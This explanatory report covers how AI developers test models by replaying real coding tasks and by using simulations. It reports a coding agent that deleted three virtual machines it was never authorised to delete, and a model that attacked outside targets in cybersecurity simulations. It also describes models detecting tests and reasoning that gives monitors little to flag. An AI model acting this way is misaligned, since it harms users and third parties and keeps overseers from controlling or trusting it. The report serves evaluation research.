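For coding agents, the simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously objectionable actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its employees began using the model. In one real case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. When it couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work.

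OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's replies for serious misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but some of it could be misbehaviour by Astra that the monitor missed. The monitor judges misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning, and the system card also reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Having people examine a sample of both models' actions, without the reasoning, would help to show how much the monitor missed.

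Astra also seems to have been more suspicious of the replay. Its reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original jobs. The comparison with the original jobs isn't exact because a mixture of models did them, and Astra might voice the same suspicion during real work. In tasks where neither model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Even so, the finding that GPT-5.2 could hardly tell replayed chats from real ones may not hold for a stronger model working with simulated tools.

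*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes two sources of a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Suspicion caused by the task itself will also arise in real use, so the evaluation remains a fair guide, but it may not be if the artificial surroundings are responsible. The institute separates the two by comparing its evaluations with its own staff's use of Claude Code. Other outside evaluators that use a coding agent could do the same with logs of their own work.

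### Abilities that old conversations don't call for

Replayed conversations, like the logs they come from, are biased towards the ways people already use the assistant. Suppose a developer gives its assistant the ability to make phone calls. When old requests for help planning a difficult call to a landlord are replayed, the new model will give advice, as its predecessor did, and the developer won't learn whether it would agree to a rent increase if it made the call itself.

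Astra's results illustrate why developers also need tests written for a particular danger. In the replay of 54,218 coding tasks, the monitor found no behaviour at its highest level of severity, which covers only actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. The UK institute put Astra in simulations of difficult cybersecurity challenges where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge, for example by trying to get malicious code accepted into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

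Ordinary coding jobs would rarely have put Astra in that position. But in the written scenario, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, which is the weakness replays are meant to avoid. The institute doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's behavior.

More realistic simulations could reduce this uncertainty. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that drafts several versions of each event in a test. A copy of the model under test critiques each version's realism, and the simulator continues with the most convincing one. For coding tests, the model also runs inside the kind of software real coding agents use. A developer could simulate the phone calls the same way, taking the tenants' problems from the log and inventing only the landlord's side.
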